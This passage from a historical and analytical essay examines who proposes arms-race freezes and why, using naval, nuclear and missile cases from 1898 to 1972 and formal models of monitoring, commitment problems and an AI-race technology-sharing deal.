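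More than 30 countries had joined by the end of 2023. Most were American allies that had no anti-satellite missiles to test, so their promises did little to limit the weapons that worried the United States. They did make a future test more embarrassing for the country that carried it out.

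## The view that money, politics and fear explain offers better than rank

According to the third view of who proposes freezes, a power's rank matters less than money, politics and fear, which can push a leading power to propose one as easily as a trailing power. Sergei Witte wanted to spare Russia the cost of new field guns, Winston Churchill had to satisfy Liberals who disliked paying for battleships, and Lyndon Johnson was cutting the defense budget when he proposed a missile freeze. Russia was behind in field guns, while Britain was ahead in battleships and the United States in missiles.

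This view also helps explain why the other two can look so convincing. Suppose governments made 40 offers in a century, 20 from whichever side was ahead and 20 from whichever was behind. An author who thinks freezes are a tactic of the weak could fill a chapter with six real offers from the trailing side, and another author could fill one with six real offers from the leading side. People tend to remember the offers that fit a story, such as the one from the Tsar who could not afford guns, and forget the ones that came from a budget dispute and led nowhere.

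But budgets are nearly always tight, and some voters nearly always want to spend less on arms, so a historian can find such pressure behind almost any offer. Germany before 1914 had rising taxes and a parliament growing tired of naval bills, yet it turned down every proposal for a halt. The explanation is more convincing when the pressure rose shortly before the offer, and when the government would have struggled to get the weapons even without a freeze, both of which were true of the United States in 1921.

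### The Washington Conference of 1921 and 1922

In 1916 Congress approved ten battleships and six battle cruisers, which were as heavily armed as battleships but faster and less well protected. Both types were called capital ships. By November 1921 the United States had finished one of the 16, and some of the others were more than 80 percent complete. Japan planned a fleet of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers, all less than eight years old, and its naval budget had grown nearly fivefold between 1917 and 1921. Britain still had the largest fleet, but many of its ships were old.

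The United States was behind Britain in ships afloat but catching up fast, with more capital ships on the way than Britain and Japan combined. A country in this position would seem to have little reason to ask for a halt.

However, Congress no longer wanted to pay for naval construction. The war was over, the economy was in recession, and peace groups were well organized. In May 1921 the Senate voted 74 to 0 to ask President Warren Harding to invite Britain and Japan to talks on reducing naval construction. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference* (Costlow, 2022) argues that Congress wanted to placate the peace groups and balance the budget, and that the conference mostly confirmed decisions that politicians had already made at home. Harding planned to speak "sweetly and patiently" to the other naval powers and, if they refused, to compete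 with them in building ships.

Charles Evans Hughes, the secretary of state, opened the conference on 12 November. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), which was presented to the Senate, records that he read out much of the Tsar's 1898 note and described how little had come of it. He said the time for resolutions had passed and warned of uprisings by people desperate to escape the burden of arms, a fear that must have seemed realistic four years after the Russian Revolution. He then proposed that nobody build capital ships for ten years, and announced which ships each navy should scrap.

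| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ships to scrap or cancel | 15 (618,000 tons) | 4 (172,000 tons) | 7 (289,100 tons) |
| Older ships to scrap | 15 (227,740 tons) | 19 (411,375 tons) | 10 (159,828 tons) |
| Total tonnage given up | 845,740 | 583,375 | 448,928 |
| Capital ships kept | 18 | 22 | 10 |
| Later ceiling on tonnage | 500,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 |

Japan would also drop eight planned ships that it had not started work on. The Tampa Times reported that the plan would destroy 66 ships, which seems to leave out the four new British ones that had only been ordered. The United States would give up 45 percent of the total tonnage and most of the modern ships. Hughes said the country had already spent over $330 million on its 15.

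This was a large sacrifice on paper, but it is unclear how many of these ships Congress would have paid to finish. If Congress would have paid for only a few, the United States was trading ships it might never have had for real cuts by its rivals. The British and Japanese governments couldn't be sure of this, and they had more to fear from a race than from the treaty.

Not counting the old ships that all three navies would scrap, the United States had about 500,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 604,000 and Japan 300,000. If all three had completed the new ships in the table, the American fleet would have reached about 1.12 million tons, the British 776,000 and the Japanese 589,000. Britain would have dropped to 69 percent of American strength and Japan to 53 percent, while Hughes was offering Britain parity and Japan 60 percent.

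Britain was also short of money. In 1919 the cabinet had told the armed forces to budget on the assumption that there would be no great war for ten years, and the navy had taken severe cuts. Its leaders concluded that they could not match American construction at an acceptable cost. The cabled newspaper report *Washington Conference* reports that on 15 November Arthur Balfour accepted the plan in principle for Britain, and Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, did the same for Japan.

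Katō had designed the eight-eight fleet himself, but when the American invitation came he said there was "no chance" of building it and that he wanted to scrap it. The ratio was the harder question for Japan. Its navy had decided it needed at least 70 percent of American strength, and the Americans would not go above 60. Katō asked the senior admirals in Tokyo what to do. They replied that 70 percent was absolutely mandatory, but that they would accept less because Japan obviously could not compete with the United States in numbers if the talks failed. Katō told colleagues that the ratio would also tie the Americans down. The powers also agreed not to expand their fortifications on certain Pacific islands, which made it harder for the American fleet to fight near Japan.

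Another senior officer in the Japanese delegation, Katō Kanji, disagreed with him. Costlow writes that on the day Japan accepted, Katō Kanji shouted in tears that war with America had begun. The signed treaty let Japan keep the battleship Mutsu, which Hughes had wanted to scrap, and raised the ceilings to 525,000 tons for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan. France and Italy each received 175,000.

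The conference therefore supports the third view on why the United States made the offer, since money and voters pushed a country with excellent prospects into proposing a halt. It gives less support on why Britain and Japan accepted, which they did largely because they expected to fall behind. Even here, money and rank are hard to separate, because Japan was short of money compared with a much richer rival. If all three countries had been equally poor, the American threat to race would have put little pressure on the other two.

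### What the navies built instead

Hughes had also wanted to limit smaller warships. He proposed limiting the United States and Britain to 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers, 90,000 tons of submarines and 80,000 tons of aircraft carriers each. Japan's limits would be 270,000, 54,000 and 48,000 tons. He left out naval aircraft because commercial aircraft were too easy to convert to military use. France insisted on a large submarine force, and Britain would not limit the surface ships it needed to hunt submarines. The final treaty capped carriers, but it limited cruisers only to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns per ship, so each country could build as many as it liked.

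Navies soon treated the maximum as a standard. Britain and Japan moved money into large cruisers, and Japan took the lead in designing them. Its cruisers were faster than American ones and had more guns and a longer range. The Japanese navy thought of them as substitutes for battleships. Navies also competed more in destroyers and submarines. A treaty signed in London in 1930 limited all these classes, but Japan left the treaty system at the end of 1936.

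Costlow argues that arms control, including the treaty, helped create the window in which Japan attacked the United States. In the 1920s and 1930s, Congress hesitated to pay for new warships because the next agreement might require the navy to scrap them. In September 1941 a Japanese government paper argued for attacking soon, before American naval strength overtook Japan's the following autumn.

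This argument is hard to reconcile with Costlow's own claim that the conference only confirmed what politicians had already decided. If Congress was unwilling to pay for a large navy in 1921, it would probably have built slowly even without a treaty. Expecting further agreements may have made Congress more reluctant, but the treaty allowed the United States far more cruisers than it chose to build in the 1920s.

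### The American freeze campaign

In the early 1980s the pressure for a freeze came from citizens. Randall Forsberg first presented her idea in a speech to peace groups, some of which wanted the United States to stop making and deploying nuclear weapons on its own. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she told them that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop. She later told Time, in *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, that the goal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral" to get people involved. Few people noticed her proposal until November 1980, when voters in three state senate districts in Massachusetts backed a freeze. By the end of March 1982, some 170 members of Congress supported it.

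President Reagan rejected her premise of parity at a news conference on 31 March 1982, when a reporter asked why he didn't negotiate a freeze first and reductions afterward. He replied that the Soviet Union had "a definite margin of superiority" and that a freeze would leave it with no incentive to reduce (Reagan Library transcript, 1982).

Time, in *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control*, noted that no recent president had come as close as Reagan to saying that the United States was inferior. The Texas Observer (1982) doubted that Reagan could justify the claim and pointed to the Defense Department's annual report for fiscal 1982, in which the outgoing Carter administration had described the United States and the Soviet Union as roughly equal. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Scientists' Declaration on the Nuclear Arms Race*, some American scientists wrote that the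 United States had mostly led the race in technology, and had been first with thermonuclear weapons, nuclear submarines and solid-fuel missiles.

How we classify this case depends almost entirely on whose count we accept. If Reagan was right, the trailing power refused a freeze, which contradicts the idea that freezes appeal to whoever is behind. The Soviet government, the leader on his count, also welcomed the campaign and, according to United Nations records, called a mutual freeze "close to the Soviet point of view", as we would expect from a country that wanted to stay ahead. If Forsberg was right that the two sides were at parity, rank explains nothing in this case.

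Fear and politics explain more of the nuclear freeze campaign. Forsberg wrote the proposal to appeal to ordinary people who were frightened of nuclear war, and it spread because many were. It also put pressure on a government that disliked it. Reagan praised a rival resolution in Congress that called for cuts to equal levels, and in May 1982 he proposed large reductions in strategic missiles. He had called for reductions before the campaign became so prominent, so voters probably affected the timing of his offers more than their content. In May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate never passed it. Time reported in *Diplomacy* that the House vote stung Reagan.

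### Brezhnev's moratorium on missiles in Europe

In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles, Pershing IIs and cruise missiles, in Western Europe from late 1983 unless talks made them unnecessary. The missiles were a response to the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads and a range of about 4,800 kilometers. In March 1981 Leonid Brezhnev proposed a moratorium in *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Reagan*. Both sides would freeze the number and quality of their medium-range nuclear forces in Europe from the start of talks until they had a treaty. He described the existing forces as in equilibrium.

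The United States did not take up the idea, but on 16 March 1982 Brezhnev announced that the Soviet Union would stop deploying SS-20s in its European territory. The halt would last only as long as the United States made no "practical preparations" to deploy its own missiles. He threatened to put American territory within range of similar weapons if the United States deployed them.

The White House replied the same day that this "unilateral moratorium" was neither unilateral nor a moratorium. Its statement, also published by the Reagan Library (1982), objected that the Soviets could keep adding SS-20s east of the Ural Mountains, many of them still within range of Western Europe. The Soviet Union already had 300 of the missiles, with 900 warheads. NZPA-Reuter's *West sees Soviet missile freeze as propaganda ploy* quoted Edwin Meese, a White House counselor, comparing the offer to freezing the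 score of a football game two-thirds of the way through, with one side ahead 50 to nothing.

Which side led depended on which weapons were counted. The United States claimed that the Soviets led six to one even when it included aircraft and other systems, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. gives breakdown of arms 'imbalance'*. Tass, the Soviet news agency, called these figures "absolutely fantastic". The Soviets put NATO slightly ahead, with 986 systems to their own 975. Time's *A New Numbers Game* explains that they included British and French forces and American aircraft and submarines based in Europe, but left out some of their own fighter-bombers and submarines.

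Each way of counting had some justification. A British missile could destroy a Soviet city as surely as an American one, so the Soviets had a reason to include it. But the moratorium mainly concerned new land-based missiles, in which the Soviet Union was far ahead and about to lose part of its lead. In the weapons the offer limited, the Soviet Union was a leading power trying to stop its rival from catching up, so the second view explains the offer better than the third.

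There is little sign that Brezhnev made the offer to save money. *SS20 spread 'halted'* reported that a Soviet spokesman, Leonid Zamyatin, had already said the Soviet Union had put no new SS-20s in Europe since November 1981. If this was true, the moratorium only promised to continue a four-month-old halt. Reagan complained in March 1983, in a speech transcribed by American Rhetoric, that the Soviet total had grown from 800 warheads at the end of 1979 to more than 1,200, but his figures don't show how much of that growth came after the pledge.

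Politics did matter, but mainly in other countries. The CIA's *Soviet Strategy To Derail US INF Deployment* (1983) concluded that the Soviets were using offers and threats to influence NATO governments, above all West Germany's before its elections that March. They wanted NATO to delay deploying its missiles and to abandon its "zero option", under which the Soviet Union would have destroyed all its medium-range missiles if NATO deployed none. An offer aimed at a rival's voters, rather than a government's own, needs no unrest or shortage of money at home, and a government of any rank can try it.

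Contemporaries found the purpose of Brezhnev's offer hard to judge. *Nuclear weapons move* (1982), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, asked whether he was negotiating or trying to impress a European audience, and had much the same doubt about Reagan's reply. An analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London saw propaganda in the offer but also thought the Soviets were "desperately concerned" that the talks might fail. NATO began deploying its missiles in November 1983, and the Soviet Union walked out of the talks.

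### Monitoring as a reason why offers fail

A state may also refuse a freeze for reasons that have little to do with rank, money or voters. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle is monitoring. States need to see enough of each other's forces to know that nobody is cheating, but seeing that much may also show them how to win a war.

In their model, one state could arm in secret while another tries to detect it. An agreement without inspections can work if and only if

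δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

λ is the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects a program that has not yet succeeded. S is the two states' combined savings from keeping the agreement, all of which the monitoring state could offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the cheater is if it succeeds than if it is caught. The program costs k, and δ is a discount for waiting. The left side is what the cheater can expect to lose when the agreement collapses, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

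For example, let S be 10, G 40 and k 1, and ignore the discount. If a secret program has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in each period, the agreement works as long as the other state would detect it at least 22 percent of the time. If the chance of success is 20 percent, the required detection rate rises to about 63 percent. Weapons that states can build quickly therefore need much closer monitoring.

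Inspections make cheating easier to detect. In the model, if they revealed nothing else, states could always find a level of inspection that made an agreement work, however tempting it was to cheat. In practice, inspections also reveal secrets. The agreement fails if even the least intrusive inspections that would deter cheating expose so much that the inspecting state would rather attack or arm.

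Coe and Vaynman test this with case studies from three settings, which they chose because the periods, weapons and countries differ so much:

- Iraq blocked the most intrusive inspections between the Gulf War of 1991 and the American invasion of 2003, although it had ended its weapons programs by 1996. The office that had hidden the programs also protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown.
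- Between the world wars, the powers limited capital ships but not armies or air forces. Capital ships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them. Britain refused the inspections that limits on other forces would have needed, partly because they would have shown how low its stocks had fallen.
- During the Cold War, talks on medium-range missiles failed in 1983, when the United States was asking to inspect almost any missile site at any time. They succeeded in 1987 with narrower inspections, including a sensor that could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of others.

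The arms races in these settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The paper claims that domestic politics is an obstacle mainly because inspections are so revealing, but the naval cases make this hard to accept. The naval holiday Churchill proposed in 1912 and 1913 covered the same kind of ship as the Washington treaty. Britain had worried in 1909 that Germany was secretly speeding up construction, but battleships were nearly as hard to hide before the First World War as after it. The main changes by 1921 were in who the rivals were, what they could afford and what their voters would tolerate.

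They compare Johnson's failed freeze of 1964 with the strategic arms talks of 1969 to 1972, and attribute the later success to better satellites, which allowed each side to count missiles without inspectors. But the Soviet Union had also caught up in the meantime, so we can't tell from the comparison which change mattered more.

### Evidence on money, rivalry and domestic change

*Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert 2025), a Leiden University dissertation, provides the most direct test of the role of money. In a chapter written together, Lippert and Jordan Becker examine 29 agreements on conventional weapons between European rivals since 1918 to find out when the stronger side accepts a loss of relative power. They scored each case on whether the stronger side saw the wider international order as favorable, whether it saw the military balance as unstable, and whether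 it was struggling to pay for its superiority. They expected that the stronger side would accept such a loss only if it was struggling to pay, but that this alone would not be enough.

The stronger side accepted a loss in seven of the 29 agreements. The theory predicted four of these losses and missed three, including the Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935, in which Britain let Germany build up to 35 percent of British tonnage. It also predicted three losses that did not happen. It was therefore right in 23 of the 29 cases, one more than if it had always predicted no loss. The theory does better than this comparison suggests, because it identified more than half of the rare losses. However, the authors scored the conditions from historical accounts, knowing how each case had ended, and there are too few cases to say much about money in particular.

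Lippert's results also give some support to the suspicion that freezes protect whoever is ahead. Most of the agreements preserved the existing balance, and the chapter argues that stronger states have much more power over the terms.

The political scientist Tobias Risse reached a related conclusion in *Interstate Rivalry, Major Power Status, and State Support for Arms Control* (2025), which compared a new measure of states' support for arms control with their rivalries. Earlier work using votes on 1,178 UN General Assembly resolutions had found no significant effect of rivalries and disputes on support across all states. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control*, the newer study found that rivalry with a major power is associated with lower support, but only among states that are not major powers themselves. Risse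 attributes this to major powers' ability to shape negotiations so that the limits fall mainly on others.

If this is right, rank matters a good deal, though not in the way critics of weak proposers suppose. Weaker states in a rivalry with a major power are less keen on arms control in general, perhaps because they expect to lose the negotiation. But a major power may still trail a weaker rival in a particular weapon. The study also measures only support for arms control, and a state may support many proposals without making any.

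Politics also affects which proposals states support. In another study by Risse, which the Peace Research Center Prague also summarizes, democracies supported conventional arms control no matter who started it, but supported nuclear arms control only when democracies led it.

Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that changes of leader or social unrest can make arms control agreements easier to reach, because they make a rival's future behavior uncertain. She draws on data on arms control agreements and case studies of the superpowers, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Egypt. In her account, rivals that had relied on informal understandings now want something in writing, and sign agreements with light monitoring. Rivals that had expected each other to cheat may take a chance on cooperation, but with intrusive monitoring. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power and the missile treaty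 of 1987 seem to fit the second pattern. Her work is probably the best support in recent research for the idea that events inside a country can matter more than its rank, but it mainly explains when rivals reach agreements, not which of them proposes one first.

None of this research includes a full list of government offers, both refused and accepted. A list of agreements would omit Churchill's naval holiday, Johnson's freeze and Brezhnev's moratorium, because none of them led to an agreement. A useful list would record who proposed each limit, how the two sides compared in the weapon concerned, whether the gap was growing or shrinking, and how much domestic pressure the proposer faced. Private offers would be the hardest to find. The list would also need to include years without proposals, because a shortage of money explains little if governments were just as short of money in those years.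 Russia, for example, was in worse financial trouble after its war with Japan than in 1898, but it did not renew its proposal.

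## Who gains when a competition is frozen

A freeze helps whichever side would otherwise lose ground, so the first two views of who proposes freezes depend on different trends. People who expect trailing powers to propose them assume that the leader is pulling away, while those who expect leading powers to do so assume that the lead is shrinking.

### One ranking with two possible futures

Suppose side A has 100 missiles and adds 20 a year, while side B has 70 and adds 10. After five years, A would have 200 and B would have 120, so A's lead would have grown from 30 missiles to 80. A freeze today would keep the lead at 30, so we would expect B to propose it.

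If A instead adds only 5 missiles a year and B adds 12, B passes A after a little more than four years, and after five years A has 125 and B has 130. The same freeze now protects A's lead, so A is more likely to propose it. A is ahead today in both cases, so we can't predict who will propose a freeze from today's ranking alone.

This assumes that both sides keep the freeze, have nothing else useful to build, and care only about the balance. The table shows the results when the first two assumptions are relaxed, and what each side saves. All figures are for the end of five years.

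| | A adds 20 a year, B adds 10 | A adds 5 a year, B adds 12 |
|---|---|---|
| No freeze | A 200, B 120 | A 125, B 130 |
| Freeze that both sides keep | A 100, B 70 | A 100, B 70 |
| Freeze with substitution | A 150, B 95 | A 112.5, B 100 |
| Freeze while B builds secretly at half speed | A 100, B 95 | A 100, B 100 |
| Missiles not built if both comply | A 100, B 50 | A 25, B 60 |

The substitution row shows what happens if both sides spend the money they save on other weapons that give half as much strength for the same price. When B is catching up, A then keeps a lead of only 12.5 under a freeze, instead of 30. When A is pulling away, the freeze still helps B but leaves it 55 behind. If the other weapons were as useful as missiles, the freeze would change nothing. Some Russian officers hoped in 1898 to move money from soldiers to railways, and navies built large cruisers after the treaty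 of 1922 limited their battleships.

Secret building by B matters most to a leader that is pulling away. If B cheats at half speed, A ends up with a lead of 5 missiles instead of the 80 it could have had. A leader that B was about to overtake has less to lose, because ending up level with a cheating rival is still slightly better than falling behind. But this leader may believe it is still 30 missiles ahead and prepare too little.

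Savings can matter more to the poorer side even when they are smaller. Suppose each missile costs $1 million, and over five years A has $1 billion to spend on defense and B has $200 million. If A is pulling away, a freeze saves A 10 percent of its budget and B 25 percent. If B is catching up, a freeze saves A 2.5 percent and B 30 percent. B would give up its chance to overtake A, but a government short of money might accept that, or even propose the freeze. It could also spend the savings on its economy and return to the competition later, stronger.

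### Why a rising power's promises are not enough

If B is about to overtake A, B could keep building instead of offering a freeze, and promise not to use its new strength to demand more from A. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon explains why A should not rely on this promise. Once B is stronger, it can get more by threatening war, and no higher authority can hold it to its word. This commitment problem can arise even if both sides understand each other perfectly and neither wants a war.

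In Fearon's model, the rising state makes a demand in each period about how to divide whatever is in dispute, and the declining state accepts or fights. The rising state would win a war with probability p₁ now and with a higher probability p₂ in every later period. War costs the declining state c, and δ is the discount for waiting one period. The declining state attacks now, even if the rising state offers it everything for the first period, when

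δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

For example, suppose δ is 0.9 and war costs the declining state the value of everything in dispute for one period. If the rising state's chance of winning is about to go from 40 to 45 percent, the declining state can expect 5.05 from peace and 5 from war, so it accepts peace. If the chance is about to reach 70 percent, peace is worth only 2.8, so the declining state attacks because it fears the terms it would have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion.

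In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power cause several kinds of war that scholars had treated separately. Powell also describes a different cause, the cost of staying armed, because a state may prefer to fight if maintaining enough forces to deter its rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. A freeze could ease both problems by slowing the shift in power and making deterrence cheaper.

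A rising state can therefore have a good reason to accept a freeze that seems to benefit only its rival. Fearon notes that it may gain by limiting its own new strength if this keeps the rival from attacking. That reason disappears if an attack was never likely. A freeze also has some of the same weakness as a promise, since the rising state can leave it. If A and B stopped building missiles for five years and then resumed at 5 and 12 a year, B would overtake A after a little over nine years instead of four, so A would have gained time but no assurance of keeping its lead.

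The commitment problem may also keep states from making some offers at all. In 1914 German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let it pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but Fearon argues that such a deal was so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing.

### Paying the laggard with technology

A leader can also try to make it worthwhile for the other side to stay out of the race. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models two states competing to reach a transformative form of AI. Research costs money, produces discoveries at random and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. Nobody knows how many discoveries the goal will take. The winner gains a lasting benefit, and the loser suffers lasting harm.

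In the proposed deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older discovery, which keeps the gap constant. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing. While the deal holds, the leader is sure to finish first, the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and both face fewer accidents.

When the stakes are high, the deal may work only if the leader's advantage is neither too small nor too large. In one example, both sides keep the deal if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the leader is only one ahead, the laggard would rather race. If the leader is three or more ahead, it has too little to fear from the laggard and would rather stop sharing.

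Offering the laggard cash to stop its research can fail where offering to share discoveries works. If the leader keeps researching while the laggard stands still, the gap grows until the leader no longer needs to pay. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal at the start. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to threaten to resume the race. For some parameter values in the model, the sharing deal survives even if the leader can't tell whether the laggard is doing secret research, because that research costs too much or is too likely to cause an accident that reveals it.

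This freezes only one side and requires the laggard to accept losing. The model also fixes the harm from losing in advance and ends the competition once someone wins, so it leaves out the problem Fearon describes, that a much stronger winner could later demand more. Observers usually put the gap between American and Chinese AI at a matter of months, but the model's units can't be converted into months, so we can't tell whether that gap is in the right range.

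Stafford and Trager compare the deal to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and secured a right to civilian nuclear technology. Many of these countries objected that the first American and Soviet drafts offered too little in return. But some research finds that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, which suggests that the shared technology may not stay separate from weapons technology.

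### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

In October 1957 the physicist Isidor Rabi told President Eisenhower that the warhead on Soviet long-range missiles would probably have a flaw. The United States might make it fizzle by setting off a nuclear explosion near it at high altitude, but Soviet scientists seemed certain to fix the problem if they kept testing. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), Eisenhower recalled that he had often said that if the United States was ahead, it should agree to stop testing "in order to freeze our advantage". Rabi replied that more tests would improve American weapons, but the Soviets would catch up.

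A working group under another physicist, Hans Bethe, made a similar forecast the following March. Its *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group* (Office of the Historian) predicted that the United States would lead in nearly every weight class of warhead by the end of 1958, after the Hardtack test series. The group thought the Soviet Union would probably improve faster after that because it was behind, and that with unlimited testing the two countries would end up about equal.

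The group still could not agree whether a halt would help the United States. By then the Soviet Union would probably have warheads for most of its major military needs. The United States needed lighter warheads, partly because its rockets could carry less and its submarine missiles had to fly about twice as far. Both countries could also make up for imperfect warheads with better missiles.

American officials were much less interested in a halt where they were behind. In April 1958 John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, reviewed the options with his advisers and sent the president a record of the discussion (Dulles 1958, *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower*). The government's science advisers favored an inspected halt to nuclear tests after the Hardtack test series. But Dulles set aside an idea that included a halt to missile tests, because the Soviet Union seemed significantly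 ahead and might end up with a working missile while the United States had none. James Killian, the president's science adviser, said his committee worried that the Soviets might ask for a missile-test halt. A quick offer on nuclear tests might make it harder for them to link the two.

Lewis Strauss, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, and Donald Quarles of the Defense Department disagreed that the United States would gain from stopping nuclear tests, and wanted to continue them. Dulles was thinking less about warheads than about allies, and feared that the United States might lose Japan, Germany and Britain over the next few years if it did nothing to show an interest in reducing arms. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) recounts that in August Eisenhower told Strauss that the commission's position offered nothing except an endless arms race.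 The expected advantage made a halt easier to accept but was probably not the main reason for it.

The Soviet Union and the United States each tried to stop nuclear testing at a convenient moment. The Soviet Union announced a halt on 31 March 1958, days after finishing its largest test series yet. Time reported that the Soviets called on the United States to follow and said they would otherwise be free to act. The Americans went ahead with their Hardtack test series. On 22 August, Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from the start of test-ban talks, which opened on 31 October, and all three nuclear powers fitted in more tests before that date. The Soviet Union tested twice more, on 1 and 3 November, and Eisenhower complained that it had continued even after the United States stopped with a series unfinished.

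Soviet motives are harder to establish. Burr and Montford include a letter in which State Department officials suggested that Moscow saw a test ban as a way to keep other countries from getting the bomb with little sacrifice, and to resist Chinese pressure to supply nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union was behind the United States but ahead of almost every other country, so a freeze could help preserve its lead over those countries even if it did nothing to narrow the American lead.

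The halt lasted almost three years, even though Eisenhower announced in December 1959 that the United States considered itself free to test again after giving notice. The talks stalled over inspections. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". During the halt, the American laboratory at Los Alamos secretly carried out about 35 very small experiments, each releasing less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT. Officials did not count these as weapons tests.

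In July 1961 Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that the Soviet Union would resume nuclear testing. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, only Andrei Sakharov openly objected, arguing that new tests would yield little technically and would damage international security. The tests started on 1 September, during a crisis over Berlin. More than 40 followed in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. In the Wilson Center's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961), Khrushchev defended the tests to India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, as a response to Western threats. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks of the first Soviet test but held none in the atmosphere until the next spring.

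The Soviet Union, which American scientists had expected the freeze to hold back, was thus the first to leave it. This fits the commitment problem, but the Berlin crisis and pressure from the Soviet military may explain the timing better. The Soviet Union had also lost its lead in missiles, which the moratorium did not cover. During the halt, the United States had deployed its first intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles, and by September 1961 American intelligence had concluded that the United States was well ahead.

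The resumption also showed that a state can comply with a halt while preparing to end it. American intelligence had predicted in 1957 that if the Soviets badly needed to test and the risk of detection was high, they would probably denounce a moratorium openly instead of cheating. The Soviets did announce their decision to resume, but only after months of secret preparation. In January 1963, Kennedy said in his *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* that the United States would not accept another indefinite moratorium. That August, the three powers signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, and they moved their testing underground.

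### Missile defenses and launchers, 1967 to 1972

In June 1967 President Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey, and proposed limits on missile defenses. The Soviet Union was building a system around Moscow, while the United States had not yet decided to deploy one. Over lunch Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, explained to Kosygin, whom the National Security Archive (2021) describes as "bemused", why such defenses were destabilizing. If one country could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would need more missiles to be sure it could retaliate.

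Kosygin objected that the Americans seemed to want to discuss only defensive systems, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* records that Johnson replied that he meant offensive weapons too. Kosygin said he was still shocked that McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. In London that February, Kosygin had argued that defenses could not be a cause of the arms race because their purpose was to save lives.

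The United States made the offer while it was behind in deployed defenses, but it had the better technology and could probably have overtaken the Soviet Union. McNamara's position at home explains the offer better than the Soviet lead does. He thought that a large system would be expensive and ineffective, and Congress and the military were pressing him to build one.

The Soviet position then changed. In September 1967 McNamara announced a limited American system, Sentinel. On 24 June 1968 the Senate defeated an attempt to delay it, and three days later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said his government was ready to discuss limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the talks until November 1969. By then President Nixon had replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, a system meant mainly to protect missile silos, and the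 Soviets had cut back their plans for Moscow. In December 1970 the Soviet delegation proposed an agreement on defenses alone, which Kosygin had refused to discuss, but the Americans now insisted on including offensive missiles.

The Soviet Union may have reversed its position because it lost its lead. In 1967 it had the only missile defense system under construction, so a freeze would have limited what it was building. By 1970 the United States had better radars and computers and a program that Congress had funded. But by then the Soviet Union had also caught up in offensive missiles, and some Soviet scientists had come to share McNamara's view, so it is hard to say which change mattered most.

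Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two defensive sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The countries reduced the limit to one site in 1974. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range land-based and submarine-launched missiles for five years, counting those already under construction. It did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile. The warhead totals in the table are rounded American estimates and include bomber weapons.

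| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers, 1972 | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers allowed if older launchers were retired | 710 | 950 |
| Strategic warheads, 1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| Strategic warheads, 1979 | 9,200 | 5,000 |

Senator Henry Jackson complained that the agreement gave the Soviet Union more launchers, and Congress asked Nixon to seek equal numbers in any later treaty. The administration replied that the Soviet Union was still adding launchers while the United States was not, so the freeze stopped a Soviet program and no American one. In launchers, the United States was the trailing power and was falling further behind.

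The positions were reversed in warheads. The United States had begun deploying missiles that could each hit several targets, with three warheads on the land-based Minuteman III from 1970 and about ten on the submarine-launched Poseidon from 1971. The Soviet Union did not test a comparable missile until 1973. The agreement thus restricted the launchers the Soviet Union was adding while leaving the United States free to add warheads, where it led.

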